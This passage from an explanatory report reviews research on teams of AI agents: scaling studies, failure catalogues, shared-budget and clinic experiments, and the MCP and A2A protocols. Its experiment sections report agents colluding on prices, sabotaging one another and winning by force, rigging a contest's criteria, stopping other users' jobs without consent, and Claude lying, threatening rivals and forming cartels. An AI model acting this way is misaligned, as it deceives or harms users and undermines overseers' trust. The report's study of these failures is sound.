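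The 45% figure is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data hardly determine where the expression crosses zero. The second coefficient, which represents the saturation itself, lost statistical significance when Kim and colleagues accounted for results on the same benchmark not being independent. The term for the single agent's success rate alone clearly remained significant, with a positive sign. This may show little more than that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, though Kim and colleagues treat it as support for saturation.

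The threshold did better as a rule of thumb. In 16 validation cases, covering eight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it was right in 15 (94%), which is very unlikely to be luck. Still, each score in these cases came from only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of 20 percentage points either way, and the same two benchmarks supplied 80 of the 260 configurations in the regression. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal article by Kim, Gu and colleagues, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The averages in the table include exceptions in both directions. Peer teams gained slightly on WorkBench, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Orchestrated teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, so a team may not be able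 to use the room for improvement that a low score leaves.

The regression picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, against 20% for a random choice and 54% for a choice based only on the model's capability. It was far worse at predicting the score, explaining about 37% of the variation in held-back data. A much simpler regression with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added almost nothing to the forecast. Predictions for a benchmark left out of the fitting were harder still. The study can probably help someone choose an arrangement for a familiar type of task, but not predict how well it will perform on a new type.

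Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams that mixed different models. Orchestrated mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made entirely of the stronger model, and mixed peer teams gained only 2 points. The weaker model's mistakes can easily outweigh the benefit of combining models that make different errors.

### Teams that added cost

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three. Both used a small model with seven billion parameters and fixed weights, and a program improved their prompts by trial and error. The single agent had one prompt to improve. The team had a planner that set sub-goals, an executor that acted and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled. Both had the same limit on calls to the model for improving their prompts.

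On 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. Their outcomes differed on only 16 tasks, of which the team completed nine and the single agent seven, so the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The two had equal call budgets while their prompts were being improved, but during this test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. When Dylan and colleagues also let the team use two to three times as many calls to improve its prompts, both versions scored 73.9%.

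The tie is fairly easy to explain, because the program left the planner's and critic's prompts empty and the critic never changed what the executor did. On a second benchmark, a simulated online shop, the team did somewhat worse than the single agent, though that difference could also be chance. The study is good evidence that this team was not worth its cost, but weaker evidence that it had no advantage, because 16 disagreements are compatible with a real advantage of up to about seven percentage points.

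Samway, D'souza and colleagues at Cohere (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, deliberately left the budgets unequal and measured the performance gain per extra dollar. Their main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each task, agents receive a program they can run but whose code they can't read, along with its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. An orchestrator with four or five workers, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much.

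The teams didn't save time either. They took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as the single agent when the orchestrator waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it kept working alongside them. The fastest version, which had minimal instructions, scored about 6 points lower than the waiting version because its orchestrator often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had.

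Workers added the most per dollar when they only explored the original program and planned the new one. Using them this way gained 3.8 points per extra $100, compared with at most 2.4 for any other use. This team scored as well as one that delegated planning, programming and testing, at half the cost. With a Sol orchestrator and planners running Luna, a much cheaper model, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its additional cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than a single Sol agent. Extra planners continued to help as the team grew, but extra programmers stopped helping beyond four because they split the code into more files for the orchestrator to integrate. Programming was the best use of workers on a second benchmark, Commit0, where the agents received the program's layout in advance.

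Samway and colleagues showed that teams could produce better programs by spending more money. Their comparison can't show that this required teamwork, because the single agent typically stopped after about 20 tool calls, while the teams made between 44 and 140. The single agent might also have improved if it had spent as much.

### Teams that shared their discoveries

The strongest recent result in favour of teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (17 September 2026), by Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. They had identical agents work as peers with a shared directory. They prompted each agent to choose a different approach, record its results and failures in a common log, and adopt a teammate's method only after seeing it score clearly better.

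Park and colleagues first tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. Teams of three completed 4.6% of the games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five completed 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Matching the teams of three would have taken 13 independent agents and 3.8 times as many tokens, and matching the teams of five would have taken 33 agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

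The five-agent teams succeeded in only four of the 25 games. In one of these, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. The 64 failures suggest that a single agent's success rate is below about 5%, though not necessarily zero. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five independent agents would succeed is at most 21%.

Park and colleagues also equalised the total number of actions on LP85 and another game, SB26. A single agent with five times the usual allowance never finished SB26, while the team finished it in 15% of its attempts. The single agent's success rate on LP85 never rose above 10%. When five agents shared one agent's usual allowance, they did worse than one agent working alone. These tests are fair in terms of actions, but reasoning and messages don't count towards the allowance, and Park and colleagues chose two games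 on which communication had already helped.

Teams also did better than single agents on longer problems. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 after three hours, whereas the best of 60 single agents, with the same total hours, scored 0.883. In another, a team of four wrote a 1,957-byte program to recognise handwritten digits. The best program from four independent agents took 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution took 2,461.

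According to the packing team's log, the agents improved on one another's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to benefit from this. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough for a wider search. A third then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares, which fitted pieces more tightly into the corners.

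A simple model explains why this can beat separate attempts. Suppose a task has m stages, and agent i would need time $X_{ij}$ for stage j. If k agents work independently, the task is finished when the fastest agent completes every stage. If they share each advance, the fastest agent at each stage carries the others forward:

$$T_{\text{independent}} = \min_{i \le k} \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i \le k} X_{ij}.$$

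For example, if one agent needs 10 minutes for the first stage and 50 for the second, and another needs 40 and 15, the faster agent working alone finishes in 55 minutes, while the two together finish in 25. The calculation assumes agents can recognise an advance and pass it on instantly.

Communication slows teams down at first. Independent agents led on ARC-AGI-3 until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and the digit-recognition team trailed for roughly the first hour. Communication did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks and two independent agents solved 62.4% if either agent's success counted. The benchmark's official check runs only after the agents have finished, so they often couldn't tell which partial solution was worth copying. But this comparison used only two team runs of the 89 tasks, and it can't establish why communication didn't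 help.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. The ProgramBench teams did better than a single agent but cost more, and the ALFWorld team did about as well as a single agent but made more calls, so both results could be true of the same team. Only the Microsoft and Berkeley study really challenges the view that teams do better just by using more resources, because its teams kept their lead on LP85 and SB26 over a single agent with the same number of actions. The comparison also depends on how much speed matters, since Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic enlarged groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, much of the benefit was reaching the same result sooner.

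Task structure explains much of the remaining variation in results. In Finance Agent, the workers had separate things to read. The packing problem was hard to divide, but agents could pass on a long series of improvements to one another. A PlanCraft task such as crafting a wall in three steps offers neither opportunity, which is probably why every team arrangement did worse than a single agent on that benchmark.

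Checking matters because it determines whether a message contains new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proved that if all the agents have the same evidence and get no outside feedback, their messages can't add information about the answer. The messages can still help by prompting more computation, but so can further attempts. The ALFWorld planner and critic were in a similar position, since they followed the same run as the executor. Agents that play ARC-AGI-3 separately see different things, and the game confirms when one completes a level. The scores in the packing problem also gave agents outside feedback.

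The strength of the single agent also matters, but a 45% threshold oversimplifies how. Single Sonnet 4.6 agents completed fewer than 1% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a team had plenty of room to improve on them. A stronger model can leave a team no room to improve, and Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the benchmark. A Stanford study of text-based reasoning, described in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, similarly found that teams helped weaker models more, and that they did better than a single agent when the input text was badly corrupted. But on ProgramBench the teams gained most on the easier tasks, and the small ALFWorld model got little from its team. Agents may need to be good enough to make some progress before they can give their teammates anything useful.

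### What small teams leave unknown about hundreds

The main experiment of Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, with a smaller test of up to nine. Dylan and colleagues used three, Park and colleagues up to five, and Samway and colleagues up to 17. Even within this range, the trends conflict. In the Microsoft and Berkeley study, a team of three matched 4.3 times as many independent agents, and a team of five matched 6.6 times as many. Kim and colleagues concluded that, under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. In their test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. Extrapolating from the first study would suggest that hundreds of agents are extraordinarily productive, while the results of Kim and colleagues would suggest that they are useless.

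Formulas fitted to small teams have the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew as

$$2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and about 400,000 for a thousand. It is based on averages for arrangements in which agents communicate very differently. In groups of three, independent agents took 11.4 turns on average and peer teams took 26.1. The number of turns for a thousand agents could therefore depend heavily on who can send messages to whom, which the formula doesn't include.

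A small team, such as five agents that each start with a different approach, also can't show how many distinct approaches a large group would keep pursuing. If 500 agents all copy the ten most promising methods, Park and colleagues' model implies that they search only as fast as ten independent agents, however many messages they send. Later experiments give reason for caution. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), one team of 100 fell behind smaller teams on a scientific task.

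These experiments can also miss rare failures. Park and colleagues ran 20 trials for each game and team size, which is a large number for this field, but a failure that occurs in 1% of runs still has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 trials.

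## Experiments on how agents working together fail

A low team score doesn't show what went wrong, so researchers read the record of what each agent did, or set up a situation where a particular failure is likely and count how often it happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal, as when Anthropic's worker agents researched the same supply chains. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. This can happen even if every agent is faithful to its own user, because the users may want incompatible things. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by agreeing on a price.

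These types depend on the agents' goals and don't specify what causes a failure. The cause may be the model, the instructions, the incentives or the arrangement of the team, and the best way to find out which is to change one of these and keep the rest the same. It also matters whether testing a single agent would have revealed the failure, because developers mostly test agents alone. Anderson found only two exceptions in the reports that developers publish with new models: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses.

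### The Berkeley catalogue and its successors

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of these failures. Six experts read 150 traces, complete records of a team's messages and actions that averaged over 15,000 lines each. They named each kind of failure as they found it and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after every five. Their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Finally, OpenAI's o1 model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems.

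The result was 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Category | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), straying from the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
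| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures can also occur when an agent works alone, such as repeating itself or stopping too early. The same is true of acting against one's own reasoning, the largest entry under misalignment between agents. Without that entry, the category shrinks to 19%. Tests of single agents would probably have revealed much of the catalogue.

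Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not fix these failures. They changed the design of ChatDev, a simulated software company, while keeping the same model. Giving the "chief executive" agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a step that checked the program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. These results show that design mattered for the models of the time, mostly GPT-4o, but they can't show how a better model would have performed in the original design.

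Later work supports the conjecture only in part. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the catalogue to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained 2.6 kinds of failure on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of its traces, and Gemini never did. But incorrect checking remained, and it was the strongest predictor of failure across the models. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) covers more than 1,600 failed runs, including some in which an agent could consult a stronger model. Verification failures were still common on software repairs, and consultation added a new problem, because agents often ignored the advice.

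The Berkeley traces contain little about agents competing for the same thing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports finding no examples of one type of clash over shared data in 600 of them. The agents in the Berkeley traces also all worked for the same user. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and each held files the others could not see. The models were from mid-2026 and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

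In all these runs, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents also often didn't contact one another at all, and whether they did depended mainly on whether the task description named the documents that others held. One agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but another agent, which it had never contacted, had the file. This lack of contact came largely from the instructions. Lead agents also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams, because the software gave them no way to tell a slow reply from a deadlock. That looks more like a fault of the setup than of the instructions.

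### Agents that share a budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) test how much a group loses when each person has a separate agent. In their main experiment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to look after a queue of computing jobs overnight. The jobs share a token budget that is too small for all of them. The agents have no common goal, so a failure here is a conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, although a mild one, since the requests leave room for compromise.

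In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. One user's jobs provide evidence for a decision on Monday morning, while another user says hers can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically. If no agent stops any of them, by the scenario's own figures, the budget runs out after about five hours with every job roughly a third done. The agents therefore have to stop some jobs early so that others can finish.

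The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best achievable value, averaged over 25 scenarios (22 for Opus 5 because of technical errors). The coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request, not an orchestrator with workers.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator: one agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Peer team: one agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
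| Silent team: one agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Even the coordinators fell well short of the optimum, so part of the failure came from the models themselves and would have shown up in a test of one agent. But an Opus 5 peer team lost another 34 percentage points, and this loss appeared only when separate agents handled the requests.

Many agents never tried to change a job. In peer teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. The average number of active agents per team therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose only from 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This inaction hurt teams because the jobs kept running. The share of tokens spent on jobs that never finished accounted for more of the lower scores of larger teams than any other measure Paliskara and colleagues examined. However, they used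 different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop in scores.

An agent tested alone can't show this passivity, because it has nobody to leave the decision to. But researchers might be able to measure it without running whole teams, by telling one agent that it shares the budget with 3, 7 or 15 others and recording how often it acts. This would give a response function for participation.

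Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not. The comparison with the coordinator is slightly unfair, because every lead had instructions to spend the budget where it would do the most good, whereas the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from having a leader and how much from instructions that allowed leaving some people's jobs undone.

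A related experiment suggests that knowing the priorities mattered more than having a lead. Four agents each had to get a correction into a shared software project before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all four. Peer teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. With a lead and a stated order of priority, teams of both models reached 97%. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last correction. The test was small, with three scenarios and mostly five runs of each.

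In other settings a leader made no difference. Paliskara and colleagues had AI personal assistants arrange group meals and trips in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had the message in its context in only 47% to 67%. The software delivered messages between turns, and agents often ordered before the next delivery. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. Allowing only a lead to place the order gave 47.4%, whereas blocking the order until the agent had read its messages gave 73.1%. The main problem was how the agents were set up, and a small change to the software fixed much of it.

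In a simulated clinic with 17 to 52 agents, each acting for one caller, instructions affected success more than messaging did. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones, but Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 69.5% of patients when agents could send messages and 81.0% when they couldn't, although agents in both conditions could read shared patient notes. Stricter instructions about booking and using information from other callers raised the success of teams with messaging from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

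How often agents interfere with other users' work still depends on the model. In the budget experiment, agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Another Claude model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group score can reward behaviour that some users would object to.

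### Experiments with copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the agents in each group mostly ran the same Claude model. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents had freedom to make something impressive, and over half made one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could communicate, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

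This is miscoordination, caused by the model together with a setup that gives every copy the same starting point. Researchers could easily have found it with one agent, by starting it 30 times and comparing its choices. A single run would look normal, because nothing is wrong with the name. Anthropic expects agents with different histories and different underlying models to vary more, but still less than people do.

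The job-queue experiment shows how a reasonable habit can become harmful when every agent has it. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had an incentive to send requests more often than the others and faced no penalty for doing so, so the incentives and the setup explain most of the failure. Testing one agent could have revealed the rapid requests, but one agent might not have overloaded the system. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it cautions that success would depend on the model and its instructions.

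Anthropic studied collusion with a Bertrand pricing game, in which several firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Standard theory predicts that firms with the same costs will undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices, with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel matched one another's prices to the penny on a public board. The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence because competing shops also match prices. Collusion is better judged by how far the price stays above cost.

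The instructions and incentives were probably the main causes of the collusion. Each agent was told to pursue profit, and agreeing on prices is a good way to get it. By Anthropic's account, removing the private channel changed how the agents colluded but did not restore ordinary competition. A single agent has nobody to collude with, but testing one against a scripted rival could show whether it proposes or accepts an agreement.

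The hidden-profile task, which psychologists have long used with human groups, tests whether members share what only they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two candidates for a job. All four know the same two good things about candidate A, while each also knows a different good thing about B. The facts they share favour A, but all the facts together favour B. In Anthropic's version, groups of four discussed choices like this and then voted, with 400 runs per model. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In groups of Claude Mythos 5, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of runs. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of runs, compared with the 31% expected if all four agents voted at random.

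This too is miscoordination, since all four agents share the goal of finding the right answer. Splitting up the facts made the task difficult, but results on the same task varied so much between models that the model must also be a large part of the cause. The usual test of a single agent would have been misleading, because an agent that scores nearly 100% when given all the facts can belong to a group that does no better than chance.

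Anthropic's harshest experiment gave three agents incompatible goals by having each convert the same shared program into a different programming language. All three ran the same model, and at first they did not know about one another. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it.

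Anthropic sorted the endings into four types. A run ended by force if one agent stopped the others from continuing, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs ended without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that the others simply had different instructions, repaired the damage, apologised, and asked for a human to decide.

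The total number of truces doesn't show the conflict that came before some of them. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Mythos 5 agents also sometimes settled the matter with a performance contest between the three languages. In one such run, the agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, apparently without consulting those users.

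The incompatible instructions made this conflict possible, and hiding the agents from one another made it worse. Models behaved differently, so escalation wasn't inevitable. An ordinary test, with one agent converting the program alone, would have shown nothing wrong because the agent would have met no opposition.

### Where newer models do better

Mythos 5 did much better than older Claude models at reaching truces, and better than every other model tested on the hidden-profile task. It was also harder to deceive in another Anthropic test, where an agent chose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

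That is easier than deciding unprompted to go back to a source, which none of the mid-2026 models did in the runs Shekkizhar and colleagues examined. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also recent, but their peer teams still did worse than a coordinator in the budget experiment. Greater capability may even make some conflicts more damaging, since Anthropic found that more capable models could take forceful action more quickly.

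Training can also replace one type of failure with another. Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, and Anderson reports that Claude then lied, threatened its rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to some business-specific training, and it disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents, which may have helped the July attack on Hugging Face spread.

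## Protocols for communication between agents

Most of the teams described so far had one developer, who could connect the agents in any way that worked. This isn't possible when a travel company's agent has to hand a task to the agent of a hotel chain the company has never worked with. A protocol is a published set of rules for how agents find, address, instruct and answer one another or their tools. If agents from 20 companies each need to reach agents from the same 50 other companies, custom connections would take 1,000 pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each of the 70 companies writes its software once.

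Protocols for agents do three jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a database. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Several less settled proposals, including the Agent Network Protocol, help agents find and identify agents they have not dealt with before on the open internet.

### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its database writes an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and runs them on request. Any agent that supports the protocol can then call those tools. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to ITWeb's *Why your business should care about AI agents*. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation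 had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

The MCP version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, a basic feature of earlier versions. An agent used to open a session with an MCP server, which then had to keep a record of it. This was awkward for large services, because every later request had to reach the same machine, or the machines had to share their records. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it. *Model Context Protocol Grows Up* quotes Caitie McCaffrey, one of the protocol's maintainers, calling this version the largest revision since the launch.

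AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports that MCP's developer software had 97 million downloads a month by February 2026, and that more than 10,000 MCP servers had been published. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all adopted MCP, and no other protocol for connecting agents to tools has comparable backing in these accounts.

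Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, a month after IBM Research released a similar protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's team stopped developing ACP in August 2025 and began contributing its technology to A2A, according to martyn's *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (2026). (OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets agents make purchases, has the same initials.) A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. By November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026).

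It is harder to judge how much people use A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to work with phone assistants this way, to send messages and start calls.

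But a company can support a standard without using it much. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends A2A to other developers but writes that it "continues to have low usage" and that advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. According to an image caption in Rijo's article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, a share that depends heavily on the choice of firms. None of these figures gives the number of tasks that agents from different companies exchange, which would be the best measure.

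Neither MCP nor A2A does much to help an agent find agents it doesn't already know. An A2A agent publishes its description at a fixed location on its owner's website, so a client must already know the website or find it in a directory, but A2A has no standard interface for directories. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation still planned to bring the various directory projects together. Cisco's AGNTCY project, which the foundation also took over in 2025, aims more broadly for an "Internet of Agents". The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY to Build the Open Internet* (2025) predicted that the foundation would let AGNTCY and A2A coexist rather than merge them.

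The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source proposal, starts by giving each agent a decentralised identifier, an address linked to a cryptographic key, in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2022. An agent identifies itself by signing a message with its private key, and the recipient checks the signature against a public key on the agent's website. No central company has to issue the identity. But the signature proves only that the message came from whoever controls the website and the key, and a dishonest company can control both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, lists identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that safety controls depend on.

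### One exchange over Agent2Agent

Suppose a travel company's agent needs a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights at less than €150 a night, and a hotel chain runs an agent that takes bookings. Both support version 1.0 of A2A. The travel agent first fetches the hotel agent's Agent Card, a small public file. The card gives the hotel agent's name and owner, the ways a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills, such as finding rooms and making bookings, with sample requests for each. The owner can sign the card cryptographically so that the travel agent can check who published it. The card also lists the addresses where the hotel agent accepts requests, in order of preference, each with a message format and a protocol version. The travel agent uses the first one it supports.

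Next the travel agent authenticates. A card may require a simple key, certificates from both sides, or one of several login systems. Suppose the hotel agent's card specifies OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one website limited access to their account on another. The travel agent obtains a temporary token and attaches it to its requests, along with a header stating that it uses version 1.0 of A2A. The hotel agent would treat a request without the header as coming from a client using the older version 0.3 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

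The travel agent then sends a message containing the request in ordinary English, perhaps with the dates and the price limit as structured data. A2A has no way to address the message to the booking skill, according to Workato's *A2A Protocol*, so the hotel agent has to infer from the text which of its skills the travel agent wants.

The hotel agent can answer a simple question with a single message. A booking takes longer, so the hotel agent creates a task with its own identifier and marks it "submitted", then "working". The travel agent can follow the task in three ways. It can ask for the status repeatedly, keep a connection open for updates, or leave an address to which the hotel agent sends them. If the job takes 20 minutes and the travel agent asks once a minute, it makes 20 requests and may still get the result up to a minute late. With the other two methods, if the status changes four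 times, the hotel agent sends only four updates. By default, the ordinary send command waits until the task ends or needs an answer, which Ghumare suspects is behind many complaints about agents timing out.

If the only room at the right price is non-refundable, the hotel agent changes the task's status to "input required" and asks whether that is acceptable. A2A lets the travel agent either ask its user or decide by itself. The travel agent then replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the hotel agent sets the status back to "working". The hotel agent uses a separate status when it needs more credentials to continue.

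Finally, the hotel agent delivers the booking confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for a finished output such as a document or a block of data, and marks the task "completed". This status is final, as are "failed", "canceled" and "rejected", so the travel agent gets an error if it sends the task another message. To change the dates, it has to start a new task, which it can link to the old one with a shared context identifier.

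The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents collaborate without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The hotel agent might use MCP to look up free rooms, or hand part of the job to a third agent, but the travel agent would see only the status, the messages and the result. This protects trade secrets and lets agents built on different software work together, but it also means the travel agent can't check how the hotel agent reached its answer.

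### The older agent languages

Researchers tried to standardise communication between software agents long before language models. In the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, an agent with a task announces it to the others. Agents that could do the task send bids, the first agent awards the contract to the best bidder, and the winner later reports the result. Unlike the contract net, A2A has no rule for deciding which agent does what. The travel agent could ask three hotel agents for prices and pick the cheapest, but its developers would have to write that procedure.

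The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, standardised the messages instead. Every KQML message contains a performative, a word for what the sender is doing, such as asking or telling. It can also name an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the terms in the message. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and researchers set up in 1996, went further. Its agent language defines each performative by what the agents believe and intend. For agent i to inform agent j of a proposition p, the following must hold:

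$$B_i\,p \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\left(\mathit{Bif}_j\,p \,\vee\, \mathit{Uif}_j\,p\right).$$

The first part requires i to believe p. The second requires i not to believe that j already has an opinion about p, either firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif). The purpose of the message is to get j to believe p.

Companies would have found this precision hard to use with one another. Nobody outside a program can see what it believes, so a company couldn't test whether another's agent obeyed the definition. The definition also requires sincerity, which a hotel has little reason to guarantee when it haggles over prices. And both sides need the same vocabulary. If one company's "price" includes tax and the other's doesn't, the message "the price is 140" is grammatical but misleading. By the time two companies had agreed on all their terms, they would have done most of the work of building a custom connection,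 which is probably a large part of why these languages stayed mainly in research.

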